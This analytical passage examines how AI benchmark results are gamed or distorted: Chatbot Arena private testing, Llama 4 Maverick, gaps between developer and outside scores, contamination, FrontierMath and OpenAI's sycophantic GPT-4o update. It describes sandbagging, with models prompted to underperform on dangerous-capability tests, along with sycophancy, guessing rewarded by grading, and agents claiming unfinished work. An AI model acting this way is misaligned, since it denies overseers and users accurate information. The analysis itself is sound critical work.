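Cohere's identical copies differed by 17 points. A gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time, so the result is unsurprising. Arena made the same point in its reply, adding that the margins of error overlap and that the paper had omitted them, though its current version includes them. But because such gaps are common, a developer that can discard the lower score gains from random error without anyone manipulating the scores.

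Cohere also entered two different versions of a larger model, each slightly better than the other on some internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 per cent of the time, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

Singh and colleagues also estimated the lift by simulation. Their paper puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because testing more variants can't lower the expected maximum. The larger figure implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of 65 points, and the smaller one implies 27. The margins in Cohere's own test imply errors of about 11 points. The latest version of the paper still contains both figures, but their slides for the 2025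 NeurIPS machine-learning conference contain neither.

Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that this width determined the result. Arena ran its own simulation, starting from real votes, and found a lift of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 points in the table. Arena also argued that the lift shrinks as new votes come in after release. This is right, but the change is gradual. If a model has a 22-point lift from luck after 1,000 votes before release, 1,000 new votes reduce it to 11 points, and 3,000 new votes reduce it to about 5. The developer announces the launch before most of those votes come in.

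The note's most important objection is that the simulation doesn't separate luck from the benefit of choosing a better model. Real variants differ in quality, and a developer that tests 27 of them will tend to find a better one. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, on top of the 11 points of random error. The winner's published score will then be about 46 points above the family's average, with about 35 points due to higher quality and 11 to luck. Arena regards the 35 points as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model.

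The 35 points reflect a real difference, but only in how much Arena's voters like that variant. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer nearing release usually has several candidates that are good at different things, and a clear lead on Arena can settle the choice. If voters like long, friendly answers, the selected variant will probably be more long-winded and friendlier than the others. As in the multitask model, a measured quality draws effort away from unmeasured ones. This would happen even if nobody inflated anything and Arena had unlimited votes and no random error.

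### Llama 4 Maverick

The published score of a selected variant is still informative if customers get that variant. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, and one of its models, Maverick, rose to second place on Arena. The press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were confused because Maverick didn't seem better than models ranked below it. The version on Arena was slightly different from the one they could use, and Meta had "optimized" the Arena version "for conversationality".

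Arena said in a statement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expects from developers, and that Meta should have been clearer that it had entered a version customised for human preference. Meta hadn't hidden everything, since the model's name on the leaderboard ended in "Experimental". Arena released over 2,000 of the model's battles for public review, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and tightened its rules.

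Meta gave a more innocent explanation for the gap between its results and what others found. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, attributed the gap to differences between the cloud services that ran the model. Such differences can make a new model look worse than it is for a few days, but they don't explain why Meta entered a customised version on Arena.

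In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, gave a different account to the Financial Times. He said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun had reasons to be unkind, since he was leaving to found his own company after Meta had put him under the head of a new laboratory, and the team had built the kind of language model he had long considered a dead end. Still, his remark fits what Arena had established nine months earlier, and he was an insider who thought the aim was a better score.

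LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", according to Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*. LeCun's quoted words could mean that Zuckerberg was upset about the fudging or that he was upset because the model was weak. If it was the fudging, the people who gained from it were the staff who had to show results, and Zuckerberg was one of those they misled. If it was the weak model, his anger is little evidence of who approved the fudging. Either way, the people involved lost standing, which gives other teams a reason to be careful, at least where users can compare the tested model with the released one.

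*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) treats the Llama case as a warning sign that rich companies will use benchmarks for their own ends. It also argues that most of the harm comes from practices that each participant can defend, and concedes that widespread intentional misconduct is hard or impossible to prove. Private testing is one such practice. A product team that tries 27 variants on real users before launch is doing ordinary product research, and its motive is hard to distinguish from that of a team looking for a lucky score. Entering a model on the leaderboard that differs from the one on sale is much harder to defend as research.

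### Who gets the conversations

Private testing also gives a developer data. Each battle sends a visitor's request to two models, and a developer that runs its own model sees every request the model receives. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers can ask Arena for data from only 20 per cent of that model's battles. When Cohere went from one entry to three, its share of the requests rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent.

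Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent, and 41 fully open models, whose makers also publish how they trained them, received 8.9 per cent. Arena replied that open models had 40.9 per cent of battles, not 8.8, because the researchers had left out models like Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open, since the paper's two groups together received 38.6 per cent, close to Arena's figure.

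Some developers' models also appeared far more often than others'. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34 per cent of a day's battles, while no Reka model took part in more than 3.3 per cent. Arena explained that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for visitors. This is plausible, since people return to a site that gives them good answers. But the policy also gives leading developers more data to help them stay ahead.

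The data matters because some requests recur, with about 7 per cent of those in December 2024 appearing again word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain from the data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with 7 billion parameters, drawing 0, 30 or 70 per cent of the training examples from Arena battles. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, and had GPT-4o judge its answers against those of a small Llama model.

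| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

On Arena's scale, the rise from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent would equal about 200 points, ten times the gain from picking the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model instead of human voters, so it doesn't show what would happen on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues note that rankings on ArenaHard correlate 98.6 per cent with those on Arena. But that correlation is for models in general, and it could weaken once a developer trains specifically for this kind of request, as Goodhart's law would predict.

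MMLU scores barely change, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that the gains are specific to Arena. But practice in answering real people's requests could make a model much more useful to them without helping it on an academic exam, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models became more useful. It does show that Arena's data is valuable to whoever gets it, which is enough to make the unequal shares matter.

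Arena also retired models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 88 per cent of open-weight models, 89 per cent of fully open ones and 80 per cent of proprietary ones. A retired model keeps the score it earned on older requests. In a simulation with four models, the researchers changed the mix of tasks and retired one model halfway through, and the final ranking differed from the one they got when all four stayed in.

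### A competitor as inspector

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere had several models on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this connection and explains that the study grew out of it. In late 2024 Cohere noticed that its new open-weight model appeared in few battles and asked Arena why. During those conversations, Cohere's staff learned that some other developers were privately testing several variants.

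Cohere stood to gain if people took the rankings less seriously, and each of the paper's main complaints concerns a practice that put companies like Cohere at a disadvantage. The paper's tone is also harsher than the evidence requires, calling the conduct of leading laboratories "a new low" for the field. Arena replied that Cohere had itself tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, counting image models, which was two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues counted four on the main leaderboard, all tested for the paper's experiments.

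If Arena's own comparison is right, OpenAI and xAI tested only three to five models each in a period when Meta tested 27, under the same rules and while competing for the same customers. That is evidence against the idea that market pressure forced Meta to test so many, though Meta was preparing for a big launch and the others may test more before theirs.

Rivalry nevertheless served as a check on both sides. Cohere had an advantage over academic critics because, as a participant, it received the raw requests and could enter its own test models. It didn't tell Arena that two of them were identical, just as the back-checkers in Gujarat didn't announce their visits. It also had a reason to spend money on the inquiry, which an evaluator with no models of its own might not have had. Arena then had a strong reason to look for mistakes in the paper, and it found a serious one in the simulation.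 Readers who follow the dispute have better numbers than either side would have supplied alone.

The theory of inspection suggests that competitors have little reason to expose a practice they benefit from, because an inspector looks only where it gains by catching someone. Meta and Google, which had the most unreleased models on the site, did not publish an audit. Fewer developers would probably object to a practice that helped all of them at the public's expense, such as training models to please voters.

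### Arena as a business

Arena incorporated in April 2025, the month the paper appeared, and raised $100 million in May, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*. In September it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that analyses in detail how the models of AI laboratories and other companies perform with Arena's users. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it had raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories it works with. Its annualised revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $30 million in December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026. In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

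Arena's customers pay for what they use rather than through fixed subscriptions, chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos has said, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Arena therefore probably earns more when a laboratory tests more, and a dissatisfied laboratory can cut its spending quickly. Angelopoulos also said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as companies that supply human feedback for training. Arena thus sells developers help with improving their models while running the ranking that measures the improvement.

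Arena has few competitors, which should protect it from customers' threats to leave, but it has at least one. Sacra's *Design Arena* estimates that another voting site was earning $60 million a year by July 2026, mostly by selling private evaluations and launch-day benchmarking to leading laboratories. The Next Web therefore overstated Arena's position when it reported that Arena had no direct competitor left after a start-up called Yupp closed in March. A developer unhappy with one site can take its money and publicity to the other, and rating agencies have an incentive to be lenient when their customers can do the same.

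Arena's founders answer such worries by pointing to the system's design. On a podcast in March 2026, they discussed what they call "structural neutrality" and whether money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest, according to TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos calls the site a "free and independent platform" and compares voting on it to democracy. The claim has some substance. Visitors vote without knowing which company's model wrote the answers, and Arena publishes its ranking software. Its rules also prevent it from stopping tests of a public model once they have begun, so a company can't pay to end the testing of a model that scores badly.

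These protections apply more to how votes are counted than to which models are included, how often each appears and which results stay private. Arena says anyone can audit the leaderboard with the data it releases, but Singh and colleagues found that this data left out private battles, so an auditor couldn't have used it to find the 27 variants.

### What Arena changed

Arena's rules have changed a good deal since 2025. The table compares the five changes Singh and colleagues asked for with Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

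| Request | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every tested variant | Arena gives the results for unreleased models to the developer privately, and the developer can withdraw a model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, as far as Arena's capacity allows |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show models according to how uncertain their scores are | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
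| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

In its reply to the paper, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. In September 2025 it adopted a broader but vaguer rule. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, every model first tested anonymously carries a "preliminary" tag until it has "enough" fresh votes.

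Other rules address what happened with Maverick. By April 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), required developers that wanted a score before a model's public launch to confirm in writing that the tested model was the one they would release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. The April 2026 version also let developers choose a public model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, but the current policy no longer mentions this.

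Arena thus accepted the changes that make its scores more accurate and its records more open, and declined the two that would restrict what developers can do in private. Money can't be the whole explanation, even though a company protecting its revenue would make the same choices. Arena allowed private testing long before it had anything to sell, and it defended the practice five months before its paid service began. It may believe that helping developers pick their best model is useful, but its revenue now gives it a strong reason not to reconsider.

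In September 2026 Arena changed how it scores steerability, one of its newer rankings. The old score measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. The new score counts every turn of the conversation. Arena explained that the newest frontier models need fewer corrections and that the old score "didn't capture that advantage". The new measure is clearly better, and it also favours models from the laboratories most likely to be paying customers.

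In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which uses real sessions to measure how often AI agents take unauthorised actions, attribute things falsely or claim to have finished work they haven't done. Several OpenAI models led the preliminary ranking, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. Arena's policy has no separate limit on private variants for this index, so a developer could privately test ten versions of an agent and release the one that looked most honest, partly because of luck.

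## Developers' own scores compared with outside tests

On most benchmarks, a developer can test its own model and publish the score at launch. When it does, it chooses the prompt, the test software, the amount of computation and the competing models in the comparison table. Chatbot Arena is an exception because its scores come from visitors' votes.

Two parties rarely publish a score for the same model on the same test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, usually an outsider such as a leaderboard. Developers supplied the only score for 15.1 per cent of combinations on agentic benchmarks, compared with 0.8 per cent on safety benchmarks. Estimates of how much developers exaggerate therefore come from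 the few combinations that more than one party scored, which may not be typical.

### How large the gap is

Sam Donahue, a fellow of the research programme SPAR, matched 194 scores reported by developers with outside scores for the same model and benchmark. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) reports that the developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95 per cent confidence interval 3.51 to 6.55). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies (Donahue, *About This Project*, 2026), which would fit either market pressure or a measurement flaw that affects everyone.

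The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which pairs Donahue had. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that a language model did much of the matching and judged whether two tests had the same setup when the documentation didn't make this clear. The documentation was probably thin. In the 180 pairs for which Reuel and colleagues had scores from both sides, the developers' reports gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' reports gave 16.6 per cent of them. SPAR's own audit of the method lists 27 problems.

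SPAR also illustrates its method with a model that scored 83.7 in the developer's test and 83.5 in an outside one. It calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the average, but the average gap is 25 times larger. Both figures could be informative if most gaps are tiny and a few very large ones pull up the mean, and SPAR describes the distribution as skewed in that direction.

Epoch AI's findings were more favourable to developers. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight companies and compared the company's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with its own.

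| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

No difference between a developer's score and Epoch's was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. But tests on single models are weak, because with these standard errors a 5-point gap would have been significant for only two of the eight models. Pooled across seven models, the developers' published scores are 1.1 points higher than Epoch's on average, with a standard error of about 1 point if the errors are independent. The data are therefore compatible with no exaggeration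 or with about 3 points, but not easily with 5. The average leaves out Mistral, which hadn't published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that the company endorsed. Even Llama 4 Maverick, which had a special version on Arena, is within the margin of error here.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for exaggeration without using outside re-tests. It compared two estimates of models' general ability, one from benchmarks that at least one leading laboratory had reported and one from benchmarks that none had. If developers trained for the tests they publish, or published only their best results, their models should look better on the first set. The difference wasn't significant, with p-values averaging 0.22. This is a rough test, because a benchmark reported by one laboratory counts as reported for every developer, including those that didn't report it.

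### Different software and different prompts

Two honest testers can get very different scores for the same model if they use different harnesses, the software that formats the questions, sends them to the model and marks the answers. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on MMLU with one harness and 48.8 with another, a difference three times Donahue's average gap. Mai and Liang (2024) had already responded to inconsistent MMLU scores by testing many models with the same simple prompts in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*.

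Outsiders' scores can also be wrong. Batzner and colleagues re-ran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, the project that Mai and Liang work on. On one benchmark, HELM's records for the Pythia family of models contained only empty answers, which had scored zero. The new run produced real answers and slightly higher scores.

Prompts also affect scores. In 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, using a prompt that Z.ai had written for mathematics questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without the prompt. An outside tester without it could have reported a gap as large as Donahue's even if nobody had cheated. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and on a mathematics competition.

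A developer can also favour its own model by testing it with a better prompt than its rivals get. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it reported a score of 88.7 on MMLU with prompts that asked the model to reason step by step, next to rivals' scores without such prompts. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* puts GPT-4o at 87.2 on equal terms, so the prompts gave it a small advantage of 1.5 points. The article credits OpenAI with disclosing the difference in a caption.

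Honest errors can also favour developers. Staff will probably look for a bug if their own model gets a disappointing score, but publish a good score. An average gap in developers' favour is therefore weaker evidence of deliberate exaggeration than it looks.

### Which tests and which rivals

Selective disclosure can mislead even if every published number is right. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, from another Chinese developer, and reproduced the company's GPQA Diamond score. The model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, but only about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier, on CAISI's benchmarks. The table compares it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models it roughly matched in DeepSeek's report.

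| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | Public |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | Public |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 74% | 79% | Public |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | Public |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | Mostly secret |
| PortBench (translating software) | 44% | 60% | Secret |

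DeepSeek may have put its effort into science and mathematics and then reported the tests it did well on, as the multitask model would predict. The large gaps on secret tests might suggest that it trained on public ones, but the gap is nearly as large on the hacking benchmark, which is public. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it didn't choose them to make DeepSeek look bad. But as an American agency, it has reasons to favor a finding that American models are ahead.

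Developers also choose how to measure their rivals. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. In 22, the developer copied some or all of its rivals' scores from other reports, so the scores in the table may come from different versions of the test. Only eight developers re-ran every rival under one setup, and only eight reports included any third-party evaluation. Sometimes a developer has to copy scores because it can't run a competitor's model.

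Missing code and statistics make benchmark scores harder to check. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies of benchmarks. One of these studies examined 24 leading language-model benchmarks and found that only four came with scripts for repeating the results, and no more than ten involved repeated runs or reported statistical significance.

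Academic researchers mostly have no model to sell, but they leave out the same things. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) audited research papers that used a language model to judge which of two systems was better, and found that fewer than half of the relevant papers gave any measure of uncertainty. All 17 of the claimed improvements it could check on MT-Bench, a test with 80 questions, were too small for a test of that size to detect. Bad habits therefore explain part of the problem, though developers gain more from them than academics do.

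### FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems built by Epoch AI. The next-best model had solved 2 per cent. As Branford and Kraft recount, OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3 came out. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. The economist Paul Romer adds that OpenAI had privileged access to the problems and solutions and graded o3 with its own copy (Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*). The mathematicians who wrote the problems were presumably not told about the partnership either, in which case they worked for a developer without knowing it.

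Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch, wrote that he personally believed the score was legitimate and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it. He added that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had finished its own evaluation. His claim about incentives is hard to accept, because a twelvefold lead over the next-best model is excellent publicity. But OpenAI did have a reason not to lie outright, since Epoch was going to check the score.

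OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch measured its score at about 10 per cent. *Nobody's Perfect* reports that Epoch's explanations for the lower score included OpenAI's use of more computing time in its own test. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said in December that the company's result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the early version on its own benchmark, said that the public o3 was a different model tuned for chat. The foundation also said that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use.

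Epoch also pointed out that the two tests used different sets of problems, 180 in the earlier one and 290 in the later one. If the later set included all the earlier problems, this difference can't explain the whole drop. A quarter of 180 is 45 problems, which would still be 15.5 per cent of 290 even if the model solved none of the added problems. The rest of the drop must then come from the model, the computing budget or chance.

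Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and a model that had memorised the solutions would probably have scored far above 25 per cent. But a developer with the questions can benefit without training on them. For example, it can compare several candidate models and present the one that does best, which is how developers gained from private testing on Arena. OpenAI also got publicity in December for the headline score of a model that nobody could buy, while customers had to wait until April to learn what the model they could use would score. OpenAI described its settings accurately, so this was hardly fraud.

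### Test questions in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers, so a high score may reflect memorization. Many public benchmarks are on web pages that developers use as training data, so contamination can happen without bad intent.

Researchers can look for signs that a model saw test questions in training by comparing its scores on old and new questions. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 test of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The model regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021, but none of those added later. *Large Language Models* (2026) reports similarly sharp drops for DeepSeek models and GPT-4o on newer problems from LeetCode, another programming site. It also warns that scores on new problems can be noisy, and that filters for copied text miss paraphrased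 questions. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, cite an audit in which GPT-4 correctly filled in hidden MMLU answers 57 per cent of the time, well above chance.

Contamination also limits what an outside re-test can reveal. If a model has memorised the answers, an independent evaluator using the same questions will get the same inflated score. Epoch's close agreement with developers on GPQA Diamond therefore shows that the developers reported their results accurately, but it can't show that the questions were new to the models. SPAR's comparison has the same limitation.

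An October 2024 study cited by Eriksson and colleagues found that developers had reported on overlap between training and test data for only 9 of 30 models. Searching for overlap can only lower a developer's own score, so even a developer that contaminated its data by accident has little reason to look.

### Scoring low on purpose

Developers sometimes have an incentive to make a model look weaker than it is, because a high score for hacking or weapons knowledge can bring regulation. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test *sandbagging*. A 2024 study described by Eriksson and colleagues found that prompting was enough to make GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus do worse on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their scores on harmless ones. Further training could also make models hide specific abilities or hit a chosen score.

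This shows that a developer could do it, but Eriksson and colleagues, whose review covers work up to the end of 2024, name no developer that has. Catching one would also be difficult, because a developer can get a low score by not trying very hard. Z.ai's mathematics prompt raised scores by 5 to 10 per cent, and a company that left out such a prompt in a test of dangerous abilities could call the omission an oversight.

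Developers can also leave test results unpublished, which is easier than falsifying them. According to CAISI, Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, on resistance to attacks that hijack an agent, or on safeguards. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out. Z.ai may have been cautious or uninterested, and nothing suggests that it falsified a result. But a company that wanted to avoid regulators' attention would not have needed to falsify one.

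If self-interest explains why developers' scores differ from outside scores, developers should report higher scores than outside testers on coding and lower ones on dangerous abilities. Test questions leaking into training data, or differences in the software used to run the tests, wouldn't produce that pattern.

### What researchers already suspect

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards. Seven knew that companies can game fixed benchmarks, and one mentioned the special version of Llama 4 used on Arena. Seven relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations when choosing a model, but all eight used rankings as a rough guide to narrow their options.

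Developers may still have an incentive to exaggerate their scores even when readers expect it. Suppose readers take 5 points off every score that a developer reports. They would then treat an honest 80 as a 75, and an 80 inflated to 85 as an 80. Even a reluctant developer would have to inflate its scores to keep its place among competitors, so market pressure could sustain the exaggeration even if it no longer misleads readers on average.

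The interviews are weak evidence for that account. The participants were six graduate students and two postdoctoral researchers, all from a sample that began at one Canadian university. Five had barely heard of leaderboards before the study, and the interviewer showed them a visual guide to the different kinds, which may have shaped their answers. The participants' awareness of gaming also doesn't show how often companies do it.

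### Tests that reward guessing

Some flaws in evaluation don't favour any particular developer. Kalai and co-authors argued in 2025 that pass-or-fail grading rewards guessing and so leads models to make things up. Most exams that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one have this flaw, because a blank also earns none.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two models can each answer 60 correctly without guessing. On the other 40, a guess has a one-in-four chance of being right. One model answers "I don't know" to those 40, and the other guesses.

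| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Pass-or-fail score | Score with 1 point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |

The guesser wins by 10 points under pass-or-fail grading, although it gives 30 false answers and knows no more than its rival. If each wrong answer costs k points, a guess that has probability p of being right earns on average

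p − (1 − p)k

which is positive only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent sure, and with a penalty of 3, only if it is more than 75 per cent sure. The same arithmetic applies to training when an automatic grader only passes or fails an answer, so the reward signal can teach the habit that the benchmark later rewards.

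Some tests penalize wrong answers. Kili Technology's *Kimi K3's Benchmarks and Hallucinations* discusses the Chinese model Kimi K3, whose accuracy on one such test, AA-Omniscience, rose from 33 to 46 per cent while its hallucination rate rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Its overall index still rose from 6 to 18. Kili Technology, which sells data services to AI developers, presents this as a case of grading that rewards confident errors. But the numbers fit a simpler explanation, in which the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, and the index is right answers minus wrong ones. In that case, wrong answers rose only from about 26 to 28 in every 100 questions, while right answers rose by 13 and the model left fewer questions blank.

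A single developer can't fix pass-or-fail grading, because other people write most of the tests. Suppose a developer trains its model to admit ignorance, and buyers compare models by their average score on 20 benchmarks, of which 19 are pass-or-fail and one takes off a point for each error. With the figures above, the honest model scores 10 points lower than a model that guesses on each of the 19 and 20 points higher on the other, so its average is 8.5 points lower. Adding one good test of honesty barely helps. The developer could train the model to guess only in exams, but then the model would have to recognise when it was being tested, and its score would no longer reflect how it treats users.

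Benchmark authors and leaderboard operators would have to change their marking at about the same time. Each has reasons to wait. A new marking rule makes new scores incomparable with old ones, and developers whose models guess well would fall in the ranking and might stop reporting the benchmark.

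## Company records of how reward signals were chosen

Outsiders can't re-run a developer's training the way they can re-run a benchmark, and companies rarely publish how much weight they give each reward signal. Most of what outsiders know about these choices comes from companies explaining a failure and from employees talking to reporters. Both kinds of record exist for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, when GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI published two accounts within a week. In November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) covered the same events in The New York Times, which had interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

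### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o that spring, each with a slightly different training recipe meant to improve its skill in science or coding, or vaguer qualities such as intuition. They kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. OpenAI says it often tests small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. This time the changes included better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data, and one of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

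OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their welfare) in check. The weighted sum of rewards shows how this can happen. Take again a frank answer that scores 0.8 on correctness and 0.3 on user approval, and a flattering one that scores 0.4 and 0.9. The frank answer wins as long as correctness has more than 60 per cent of the weight. Suppose correctness starts at 65 per cent and each of three changes would take 3 points from it. Any one of them leaves it at 62 per cent, and the frank answer still wins. Any two leave it at 59 per cent, and the flattering answer wins. Staff who tested the changes one at a time would have approved all three. (OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.)

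The new signal may also have been easy to exploit. Lambert (2025), a researcher who trains language models, argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that reinforcement learning optimizes whichever reward is simplest, and that a model predicting thumbs-up clicks probably provided a simple one. Thumbs-up clicks also come from users judging answers to their own requests, and Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the request and judges the answer.

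OpenAI's two accounts don't quite agree on how new the use of user feedback was. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how the company normally shapes its models. The second describes an additional signal introduced with the update. People involved in the training told The Wall Street Journal, in an article reprinted by Mint, that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. So user approval was already a training signal, and the April update probably gave it a separate channel or more weight. Employees told the Times that staff had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

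OpenAI then ran A/B tests and wrote that the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Four employees added that users of the winning version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. The accounts are compatible, since OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things it looks at in such tests, but it didn't mention the higher return rate. The omission matters because the return rate had become an important measure of success. OpenAI had hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, says this was controversial at the time because colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT.

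The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI wrote that no one had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some expert testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees said that Model Behavior had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. These statements could both be true if the channel wasn't a formal part of the testing. In that case, OpenAI's account left out a written warning.

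OpenAI launched HH anyway because of positive signals from users, and a week later said this was "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users were soon posting examples of absurd flattery, such as ChatGPT telling someone that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday began restoring an earlier version.

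OpenAI described that earlier version, the late March update known as GG, as having more balanced responses, but it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted on X that more than one recent update had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" in the feedback it uses. Whether this would help depends on how the company measures satisfaction, because HH would have scored well if the measure was whether people came back.

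### Code Orange and "healthy engagement"

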